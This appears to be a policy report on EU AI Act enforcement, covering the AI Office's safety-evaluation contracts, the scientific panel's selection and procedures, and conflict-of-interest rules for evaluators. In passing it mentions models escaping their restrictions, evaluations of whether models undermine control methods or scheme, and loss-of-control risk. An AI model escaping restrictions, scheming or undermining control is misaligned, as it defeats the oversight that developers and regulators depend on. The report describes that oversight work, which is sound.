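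Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, wrote that the programme might lead to mandatory technical audits before advanced models are deployed. The AI Act does not generally require the Commission to approve a model before its release, and the contract cannot create such a requirement. However, the Commission could use the consortium's tests as evidence when deciding to restrict a model.

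The consultancy Technopolis Group is handling the work on sociotechnical risks, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

The lead contractors for the other three lots are harder to identify. FAR.AI says that it will do red-teaming for the harmful manipulation lot, but does not name the lead contractor. The public therefore has little means of judging whether the Commission chose a well-qualified team for the lot on loss of control, which many AI safety researchers consider the most serious risk.

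SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained in a post that AI tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. The post urged AI safety groups to bid, and advised those with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. Among the known results, specialist nonprofits won the CBRN lot, while established consultancies lead the teams for cyber offence and sociotechnical risks, although both teams include technical or academic partners.

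### How much work the money buys

The total of €9.08 million comes to about €3.03 million a year if every contract lasts three years, as the CBRN one does. If contractors charge €200,000 a year for a full-time specialist, the tender would pay for about 15 specialists: three each for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and two each for the remaining lots. The assumed rate is about twice the €101,000 that the Commission budgets for a contract agent or national expert, because it also has to cover management, offices and, for companies, profit.

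Even this estimate is optimistic, since it leaves nothing for computing, laboratory work or payments to participants in uplift studies. Six organisations share the CBRN lot's €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each, which would pay for a half-time specialist at each.

A similar calculation gives the number of evaluation campaigns, meaning thorough tests of one model for one kind of risk. Suppose half of the €8 million for the five risk lots goes to evaluations on demand, and a campaign occupies three specialists for four months. At the same rate, their time costs €200,000, so €4 million buys 20 campaigns over three years, or about four for each kind of risk. If a large uplift study with paid participants costs €500,000, the same money would cover only eight studies.

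Simpler work costs less. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a review of the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods at about £64,000 (roughly €75,000). Such a review requires a few experts to read and criticise documents, but no testing.

Several companies now release more than one advanced model a year, so 20 campaigns would not be enough to test each important model for each risk. The tools may therefore be more valuable than the campaigns, because once a contractor has delivered a working test, the AI Office's own staff can run it on a new model using only computing power and the time needed to check the results.

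### Independent experts and the evaluators that providers hire

The Commission may want an Article 92 expert when a case depends on a narrow question that neither its staff nor its contractors can answer with enough authority. For example, a provider might claim that it has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Testing this claim properly could require someone who has published research on recovering such knowledge from a model's weights. The Commission could appoint that person for a single evaluation, without a permanent post or a three-year contract.

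Appointed experts also have a clearer legal position than contractors if the provider contests the result, because the Act specifies who may carry out the evaluation and what criteria they must meet. But the provider can still challenge the expert's methods, and an expert who works on only one case may know little about how the provider's earlier tests went.

These experts are distinct from the external evaluators that providers hire to test their own models under the Code of Practice. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In its invitation, the Commission said the workshop was not intended to cover requirements for the scientific panel or for independent experts whom the Commission may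 appoint. An evaluator who meets a provider's needs under the Code does not automatically qualify to act for the Commission.

The office is now considering embedded evaluations, a closer form of outside scrutiny in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, the office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on these evaluations. The workshop's questions include whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators, which internal models and records they should see, and when a provider may delay or redact their reports.

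Embedded evaluators could see evidence that a short test would miss, such as incident records or the behaviour of a model the company uses only internally. But they would not replace the Commission's experts if their access depended on an agreement with the provider. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a stronger version, in which the EU would put safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would need many more people than the tender pays for.

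### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) helps the office with research on how to test models. Its *New paper in Science* (2026) presents an article by JRC and AI Office researchers on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening providers. According to a European Commission summary of the article, some tests give a better picture of a risk but take more time, data or computing power, or require access to sensitive systems. The article treats each type of evaluation as a curve, along which testers can choose a less demanding or a more informative version.

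Extra testing eventually brings smaller gains in precision. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of its measured success rate over n attempts is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). That is 4 percentage points for 100 attempts and 2 points for 400, so testers need four times as many attempts to halve the error. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if the result is close to a threshold, but pointless if it is far below.

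This research is useful in enforcement because the Commission may demand only the access an evaluation needs. A provider that objects to a long or intrusive test will probably argue that a less demanding one would have been enough, and the Commission needs a scientific answer to that objection.

The JRC also tests models directly. In October 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were testing these models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the Commission's scientists can examine it thoroughly without first using legal powers to get access. For closed models, they would need the provider's cooperation or a formal decision.

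The EU also pays for longer-term research that the AI Office may be able to use. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, invited proposals for new ways to evaluate general-purpose models, partly to support the office's evaluations, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. The projects should also help providers evaluate their own models, so the methods will probably be available to those companies, unlike the private tools from the safety tender.

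### The case for contracting out

Contracting can be faster than hiring. Technopolis began work about six months after the call for bids opened, while the office's first recruitment of technology specialists was still under way after nine months. Not every lot moved that quickly. Capgemini announced its contract on 5 November 2026, more than 14 months after the deadline for bids and three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, though it may have signed the contract well before the announcement.

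The delay probably did less harm in cyber offence than it would have in other areas, because cybersecurity is a particular strength of the AI Safety unit's staff, as Agence Europe reported. The largest of the six budgets therefore pays for a skill the office already has. The choice is defensible, because hacking abilities have improved quickly and realistic tests of them take a lot of work to build, but the office may need outside help more with biology or manipulation.

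Access to rare skills is a better reason to use contractors than speed. The office might need a virologist for a few weeks, then a specialist in nuclear materials, then a psychologist who can run an experiment on manipulation. Employing all of them permanently would make little sense. Many would also refuse a one-year contract in Brussels but might gladly spend a month on an evaluation while keeping their usual jobs.

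The rule that Commission staff must normally be EU citizens also does not apply to contractors. SecureBio is American and GovAI is British. SamuelK, citing an AI-generated summary of the tender's conditions, wrote that organisations from countries without the right to bid could still be subcontractors if they passed checks on sanctions and exclusions. However, these organisations have other clients, which may create conflicts of interest. SecureBio, for instance, also develops evaluations for the US government. That experience is one reason to hire SecureBio, and it could make test results easier to compare between governments.

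### The case for building in-house

At the Commission's average cost of €101,000 per employee, the tender's €3.03 million a year would pay for about 30 employees, twice the estimated number of contractors. This comparison makes hiring look somewhat cheaper than it is, since employees also need offices, computers and managers. It also assumes that the office could find 30 suitable people. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, has warned that national regulators lose technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The AI Office recruits from the same labour market.

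A more serious objection is that contractors take their knowledge with them when they leave. The tender reduces this problem by requiring tools, written procedures and report templates that the Commission can keep. But tests become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from the rest. The people who built a test are best placed to make it harder, and they may be working for someone else after 2028.

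Hiring does not fully solve this problem either, because the office's contract agents must leave within six years. A contractor that wins repeated work can sometimes keep knowledge for longer. Technopolis Group, for example, had already helped the office prepare the Code of Practice before it won the contract on sociotechnical risks.

The office may also come to depend on a few suppliers. FAR.AI works on two of the six lots. If a small nonprofit lost two or three key people, the Commission might struggle to replace it.

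Large companies are less fragile than small ones, but the work matters less to them financially. The entire €2 million cyber budget is under 0.01% of Capgemini's 2025 revenue of €22.5 billion, so the company has little financial reason to put its best people on the project. The Commission tried to spread its risk by dividing the tender into lots, and if one member of a consortium drops out, the others can share its work. Horizon research grants may also bring new suppliers into the field over several years.

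Finally, EU law limits what the Commission can outsource. In its Meroni judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks to an outside body, but not wide discretion over policy. A contractor can therefore run a test and report the result, but only the Commission can decide that a provider has broken the law or must withdraw its model.

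In practice, the line between technical advice and policy is less clear, especially for thresholds. Suppose a contractor proposes that a model becomes unacceptable when it doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous task. Measuring the increase is technical, but choosing doubling over a 50% or tenfold increase is a judgement about how much risk society should accept. The Commission remains legally responsible if it adopts the threshold, but that responsibility means little unless someone in the office understands the risk model well enough to reject the contractor's proposal.

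Contractors are therefore best used for work that is specialised, occasional and easy to check, while employees choose what to test, interpret the results and handle cases. The Commission seems to want a mixture of this kind. Its July 2026 recruitment call describes designing evaluation tools and methods as work for the AI Office itself, even though contractors are building some of the same things. How well the mixture works will depend on whether employees help build the tests or only receive them. The contract on sociotechnical risks ends in December 2028, and if a new tender takes as long as the last one, the Commission will have to open it by mid-2028 to avoid a gap.

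## The scientific panel: membership, tasks and working methods

The scientific panel consists of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI models. They serve for two years, and most of them work at universities. The panel cannot decide a case or fine anyone. Its main advantage is access to people the office could not easily employ, including Canadians, Americans and Britons. But the Commission had to choose the members partly by nationality, and critics worried that this would keep out some of the best specialists.

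### What the panel may and may not do

The AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel and lists its tasks, in the text given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel's tasks are to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks
- help develop tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks
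- advise on which models have systemic risk, and on how to classify other models and systems
- contribute to tools and templates
- support national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, if they ask for help
- support the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", in which the Commission settles disputes over a measure that one member state has taken against an AI system

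The panel can advise on disputes over how a model is classified, but the Commission decides them. For example, if a provider argued that a model above the computation threshold created no systemic risk, the AI Office could ask the panel whether the test results supported that claim.

Article 68 does not oblige the Commission to follow the panel's advice. Panel members who need information that only a provider has must ask the Commission to request it.

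Unlike the office's staff, panel members have no superior there. They serve in a personal capacity, cannot delegate their work, and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" when carrying out their tasks. The separation between panel and staff may not be complete in practice. The European Commission's list of members, on a page last updated on 5 November 2026, includes Alessandro Abate, apparently the same Oxford professor who became the office's lead scientific adviser. If he still holds both positions, he is advising the office both from within and as an independent panel member.

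The panel also differs from the Advisory Forum, which represents interested parties. An employee of an AI company can join the forum and argue for the company's interests, but cannot join the panel. According to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026), one of the forum's five permanent members, the forum also has 174 non-permanent members from civil society, academia and industry, chosen from more than 700 applicants.

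### From the first draft to the appointment

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*). It adopted the final version on 7 March 2025. Candidates could apply from 16 June to 14 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

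Selection was the slowest stage, taking eight and a half months after the application deadline. As a result, the panel did not exist for the first ten months that providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act. Its members then had two months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The Commission does not appear to have explained the wait. Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds of people had applied. The Commission had to read their applications, check their interests, and balance their nationalities and fields.

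The Advisory Forum had a similar delay. Its call also closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed both bodies on the same day. While the forum's selection was still under way, civil society groups and researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, having already asked the AI Office several times about the timetable. Since both bodies were late, the cause was probably the Commission's own procedures or workload rather than a shortage of qualified scientists.

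### How the Commission chose the members

Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent experience, together with professional experience and "proven scientific impact". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required them to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluation of models' capabilities, tendencies and effects
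- methods of risk assessment
- technical ways to reduce risks, such as safety training, filters and watermarks
- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- cyber offence, such as the use of models to find and exploit software flaws
- providers' own security, including protection against the theft of model weights
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and AI systems that improve themselves
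- measurement of the computation used in training

Candidates needed expertise in only one area, so the panel can include a lawyer who assesses effects on fundamental rights as well as an engineer who attacks models to find their weaknesses. Respondents disagreed about this breadth when the Commission consulted on the draft regulation. The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, a professional society for computing, wrote in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that the panel's remit appeared too narrow, and suggested adding ethics, law and the behavioural sciences. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) instead recommended naming technical fields in the regulation, to attract the right people and ensure the panel could assess advanced models. The final regulation covers "sociotechnical" expertise. It does not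 list technical fields, but the call for candidates does.

The regulation limits the panel to 60 members, and the Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. These three countries belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA).

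Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and no more than three. The minimum applies only if a country has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover all the expertise it needs. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is less represented on the panel.

The Commission can renew the two-year terms. It keeps a reserve list of suitable candidates it did not appoint and can use the list to replace a member who leaves. The Future of Life Institute opposed this list because a new call might attract people with more recent expertise. But the first call took almost a year from opening to appointment, so a replacement found through a new call might arrive when half the term was over.

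### Who the 60 members are

At least four-fifths of the panel's members, or 48 people, must come from the EU and the three EEA countries. The published list includes 49 members from these countries.

| Nationality | Members | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states | 47 | 78.3% |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 | 3.3% |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1.7% |
| Other countries | 10 | 16.7% |

Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so the panel's one Swiss member does not count towards the legal minimum. The share is just under 82% on the legal definition and about 83% with Switzerland included. Of the other ten members, two each come from Britain, Canada and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt and Ukraine.

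Every EU country has at least one member on the panel. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three, while 14 countries have only one. Liechtenstein, with a population of about 40,000, has none.

Most members work in academia, and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Michèle Finck is a legal scholar, Jakub Growiec an economist and Judith Simon a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology. Emilija Stojmenova Duh is a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation.

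Some institutions have several members on the panel. The University of Cambridge reports that three researchers at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined, along with two former members of the centre. These five make up a twelfth of the panel. The rules limit how many members may share a nationality but not how many may share an employer, although colleagues may be more likely to have the same views on AI risk than people of the same nationality.

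All five of the Cambridge centre's current and former members count as EU nationals, even though Britain has left the EU. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, has announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. The Commission lists them as nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China, so they take up three of the 12 places open to people from outside the EU and the EEA.

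### How the panel prepares its advice

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the implementing regulation, the panel recommends candidates for these posts by a majority of its members, and the Commission appoints them. They serve for the panel's two-year term, which the Commission can renew once.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which organises the panel's work, manages conflicts of interest and processes requests from national authorities.

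A typical task begins with a request from the AI Office. After consulting the chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them for their expertise and availability, and considers possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. It must consult members before appointing them, and members can also volunteer.

For a question about biological weapons, for example, the team might consist of a virologist, a specialist in model evaluation and a statistician. They could review a contractor's plan to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. The virologist would check whether the procedure in the study was similar enough to the dangerous one, and the statistician would check whether the study had enough participants to detect a worrying effect.

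The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence from outsiders. At least three members must request a hearing before the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions.

If every member worked on one task at a time, the panel could form 20 teams of three. Its real capacity is lower because members have different skills. If only six could assess a biological weapons study, two such studies would occupy all six.

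The implementing regulation leaves the procedure for adopting ordinary opinions, including the majority needed, to the panel's own rules. These may include a "silence procedure", where a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time, but some members may not object only because they have been too busy to read the draft.

The regulation requires a simple majority of all members, 31 out of 60, for some decisions, including the adoption of the rules themselves. Not taking part therefore has the same effect as voting against. If only 45 members took part, a proposal would need the support of 69% of them. A qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model, needs the same majority, while a request for information from a provider needs the support of a third of the members.

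These arrangements give the Commission a lot of influence over a body that is supposed to advise it independently. The Commission appoints the chair and the rapporteurs, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt or change its rules of procedure. The Commission could also avoid an awkward question by not putting it to the panel. To counter this, the regulation allows members to start work on their own initiative, including on an alert.

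### Pay, confidentiality and publication

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requested, under its usual rules for outside experts. Other members receive only travel expenses and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, the cost of accommodation and meals. Article 9 of the implementing regulation provides no fee for attending meetings, reading colleagues' drafts or chairing the panel.

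It also does not provide a fee for work that members start themselves. This weakens their right of initiative, since a serious investigation of a model could take weeks. Members with a secure university post may be able to work unpaid for that long, but someone at a small nonprofit may not. The Commission could solve this by formally requesting work that members propose, but members would then need its approval.

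Members sign confidentiality declarations and must follow the Commission's security rules for classified and other sensitive information. This matters because a rapporteur may see a provider's unpublished test results. Only the rapporteur and contributors on a task can see documents the Commission has obtained from a provider at the panel's request. The rest of the panel may therefore have to vote on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

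The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, as well as the rules of procedure. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The last exception is broad and could cover an opinion on the hacking abilities of a model that European governments use.

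### Help for national authorities

Article 69 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, also allows member states to call on the panel's experts to support their enforcement work. This could help a small country whose market surveillance authority has no AI specialists. If such an authority suspected that a recruitment tool unfairly rejected older applicants, for example, it could ask for an expert to check its analysis.

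The authority applies to the AI Office and must explain why it needs the help and why the request is proportionate. The office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete, so a question from the office can delay the decision. The office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

Member states may have to pay for this support. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act simplified the fees. A member state now pays the same rate as the Commission.

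The AI Office must consider the panel's capacity and make sure that all member states have effective access. If all 27 made one request at the same time, the teams would need 81 people, more than the entire panel. The panel's expertise may also not match what national authorities need, since the Commission recruited the experts for their knowledge of general-purpose models, while national authorities mostly supervise finished products. A specialist in the theft of model weights would be of little use to an authority investigating a medical device.

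### The first work programme

The panel began to define its work in detail on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting and the first in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
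- loss of control

The AI Office told members where it needed scientific advice and invited them to suggest topics of their own. Five days earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had met the national representatives on the AI Board to explain the panel's work and discuss how the panel, the Board and the Advisory Forum could complement one another, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

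The areas closely match the risks covered by the safety tender, so the panel would be well suited to reviewing the contractors' tests and thresholds. The office would then have a second opinion on that work from people who were not selling it.

Measuring training computation was one of the eight areas in the call for candidates, but it is not a separate area in the initial programme. The AI Office may still want advice on it soon, when the Commission next has to update the threshold for systemic risk.

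### Do the nationality rules cost expertise?

Before the Commission chose the panel, Zenner argued that it should seek the best specialists in advanced AI, wherever they came from. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready for this work, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules. The ACM committee was more concerned about the maximum of three members per country, because rare expertise may exist only in certain places.

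The guaranteed places probably did less harm than Zenner feared. Sixteen countries, including Iceland and Norway, have exactly one member. Even if all 16 of these members were chosen only because of the rule, it would have affected only 27% of the panel. The true figure must be lower, since the group includes Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member, whom the other experts nominated as chair.

A member with less relevant knowledge need not weaken the panel's advice, because the Commission can choose a team of the three best-qualified people for each task. That member still has an equal vote on an alert, however, and may abstain on a technical question, which counts as a vote against.

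The limits on other nationalities may have had a greater effect. Seven countries reached the maximum of three, and the Commission filled 11 of the 12 places for people from outside the EU and EEA. The Commission may have turned away a better-qualified German or American because of these limits, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who applied. The 12-place limit is particularly hard to justify on grounds of expertise because so much of the leading research on advanced models takes place in the United States and Britain.

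In return, the rules brought political support. Member states had to approve the implementing regulation, and Zenner wrote that they used this power to press for quotas. Without some concession, the panel might have started even later. The Future of Life Institute also defended a place for each country because it would prevent a few states from dominating the panel, and said the four-fifths rule would let the panel draw on experts from elsewhere while Europeans kept the deciding vote. A company that objects to an alert would find it harder to dismiss the panel as a group of foreigners or as the voice of two or three large member states.

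The nationality rules are less useful for connecting the panel with national authorities. A member can be a citizen of a country without living there or knowing its regulators, as the researchers at Cambridge illustrate. If the rules were meant to help those authorities, it would have been more direct to require that the panel include people who had worked with them.

How much time members can spare may matter more than their nationality. Zenner attributed much of the Code of Practice's adoption to its vice-chairs, who had practical expertise and "put in countless hours", and he wanted people in their 20s and 30s on the panel for the same reason. The implementing regulation requires members to make "the necessary effort" but sets no minimum number of days. The AI Office would get more help from a younger researcher with two free days a week than from a famous scientist who can attend two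 meetings a year, although the scientist would add to the panel's reputation.

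## What independence means for the panel and the contractors

During their two-year term, members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests. The rules are less clear about members whose organisations work with AI companies. Apollo Research, whose chief executive is panel member Marius Hobbhahn, has a team inside OpenAI. FAR.AI, which panel member Adam Gleave co-founded, has a contract with the AI Office. Contractors face looser rules than panel members.

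### The legal test

The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, this means a member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during their term, "which could affect" their independence, impartiality and objectivity.

Without the words "which could affect", a paid chatbot subscription would disqualify a member, because a subscription is a contract. Because the regulation includes them, someone has to judge which contracts are harmless. The European Commission's call for candidates left these words out and applied the ban from the date of application. The regulation is the binding text, so a member with a trivial contract could probably rely on its wording.

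The test covers every company that provides an AI system, not only those building the most advanced models, so a paid adviser to a small maker of medical imaging software could fail it. But it does not mention shares, past jobs or friendships, which the Commission has to handle through declarations of interest. The test also stops applying when a member's term ends, so Article 10 would not stop a member from joining an AI company the next day.

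### Independence from whom?

The legal test mainly protects the panel's independence from AI companies, and its independence from the Commission is less secure. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission decides whether to renew their terms, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to embarrass the AI Office. Article 68, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires the office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. The office could in principle use a minor conflict to keep an inconvenient member off a task, although there is no public evidence that it has done so.

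No rule prevents experts from sharing a school of thought or a funder. Five panel members, including the chair, are current or former members of one centre at the University of Cambridge. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, because its members have ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the member organisations and the industry. Similar ties could affect panel members who depend on the same foundations for grants.

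The declaration form asks about support from nonprofits as well as companies, so a reader could look for common funders by comparing all 60 forms. The Commission does not have to limit how many members share a funder. A limit on members from the same employer would be more practical than a ban on shared opinions, which would be unworkable because good evidence often leads experts to agree.

### Declarations and recusal

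The form in the call for candidates covers:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the past five years
- work on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies in the past five years
- research support in the past five years, including free services, for the member or the member's research entity
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
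- expert testimony and public positions in the past five years
- relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents

The final question covers anything else that could appear to undermine the member's independence. The five-year period is a year longer than the 48 months that the journal *PNAS* uses for its authors, according to Bak-Coleman. The definition of close family leaves out siblings and unregistered partners. There is no separate question about job offers, but members must report changes, including "upcoming activities".

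The Commission publishes the declarations but asks search engines not to list them. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. The Commission can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from taking part in a discussion or vote. Once the panel is working, its secretariat manages conflicts of interest, and the Commission considers those conflicts when it chooses people for a task. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules.

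The regulation requires the Commission to publish declarations but not recusals. Outsiders can therefore see that a member had an interest but may not learn whether that member stayed out of the decision.

Recusals also make it harder to pass a formal alert. If eight members had to abstain because of ties to a company, an alert about its model would still need 31 votes from the remaining 52 members, or about 60%. A company with ties to many members would therefore be harder to act against. The regulation sets the minimum majority, so the panel could reduce this problem only by limiting abstentions to serious conflicts.

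### Members whose organisations test models for AI companies

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on training intended to prevent models from scheming.

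Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

This is an agreement with a provider, but Apollo is the party to it and Article 10 refers to the expert, so Hobbhahn passes the test on a literal reading. A stricter reading would treat the head of an organisation as sharing its interests, since Apollo could lose its access over a harsh opinion about OpenAI. The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly which reading it uses.

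Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher on its website. If Watcher counts as an AI system on the EU market, Apollo is a provider, and its employees may be ineligible for the panel. The phrase "any provider" could therefore exclude people from small safety organisations that sell a software tool, which its drafters probably did not intend.

The form's questions about employment cover Hobbhahn's job at Apollo, and the OpenAI pilot is the kind of change that calls for an updated declaration. A recusal would naturally cover decisions about OpenAI, and possibly about its competitors. The issue is already practical because, since a special meeting on 9 October 2026, panel members have supplied some of the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their restrictions. The European Commission's account of this work mentions no recusals.

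METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, raises a similar problem without the same payments. Panel member Hjalmar Wijk has worked there. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI companies, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

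But an evaluator can depend on access as well as money. METR could not do much of its work without companies' cooperation, and Bak-Coleman argues that the hope of future access can influence a current evaluation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic.

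If a panel member worked for METR, none of these ties would be a personal contract with a provider. The member would have to declare the job, and the form's final question could cover close friendships. The Commission would decide whether a friendship required recusal.

### A member whose organisation works for the AI Office

Gleave's situation is different because the AI Office is FAR.AI's customer. FAR.AI leads the CBRN contract and is a subcontractor on the harmful manipulation contract, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Neither role breaches Article 10, which concerns contracts with AI providers.

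The conflict would arise if the AI Office asked the panel to review FAR.AI's tests. Gleave would then be judging the work of an organisation he helped to found, and the AI Office could give that organisation more contracts. The form requires members to declare posts in organisations with an interest in the panel's field, which include FAR.AI. Gleave could stay out of reviews of the two contracts and still work on other topics, such as cyber risk.

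Markus Anderljung, another panel member, has worked at GovAI, a subcontractor on the CBRN contract. Such overlaps make the panel a slightly less independent check on the contractors. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission should still be able to find reviewers with no connection to the contractors, although it will have fewer to choose from in a specialised field like biological weapons.

Excluding the people who know a test best from every discussion of it would waste their knowledge. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when they write medical guidelines. An expert with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The Commission's guidance allows the same arrangement.

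### Former employees who may hold shares

Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both panel members, used to work at OpenAI. Past employment does not disqualify anyone from membership, and it is not evidence that either still holds shares. But many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, so the rules need to cover former employees who have kept them.

A member must declare a holding of more than €10,000, but the regulation does not require the member to sell it. If a member held €1 million of shares in a company, and a restriction on its main model reduced the company's value by 2%, the member would lose €20,000. That is enough to raise reasonable doubts about the member's vote, even if they would have voted the same way without the shares.

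Shares in a private company can also come with ongoing contracts, such as limits on when the holder may sell. A former employee with such an agreement might fail the call's strict test. Under the regulation, the Commission would have to ask whether the agreement could affect the member's independence, and with a large holding it surely could. Anthropic itself says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

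Recusing an OpenAI shareholder only from matters about OpenAI would not be enough, because the shareholder might also gain if the Commission restricted an Anthropic model. The medical rules that Bak-Coleman describes treat ties to makers of competing products as relevant. The Commission's definition of a conflict is broad enough to cover such ties too, but it does not mention competitors.

### Academics with company funding

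Most panel members work at universities, so research funding may be the most common difficult case. A company usually pays a grant to the university, so the academic has no personal contract with the company. An academic who also advises the company for a fee does have a personal contract, and would have to end it before joining the panel if it could affect their independence.

The form requires members to declare support for themselves and their "research entity", including non-monetary support such as free use of a model. If the entity is a whole university, almost everyone at a large institution might have to answer yes, so the answer would reveal little. A declaration for a single laboratory would be more useful.

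The rules set no amount of research support above which someone must recuse themselves. A few thousand euros' worth of free computing for a translation project would be a weak reason to exclude someone from work on cyberattacks. But if a company pays half the salaries in a member's laboratory, that member should not vote on whether the company's model is dangerous.

### Contractors and experts appointed for one evaluation

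| Role | Ties to AI providers | Public declaration of interests |
|---|---|---|
| Panel member | No job or contract that could affect independence during the term | Required |
| Expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 | Must meet the same criteria as panel members | The duty in Article 68 applies only to panel members |
| Contractor | The Commission checks for conflicts that could harm performance of the contract | Not a general requirement of EU procurement law |
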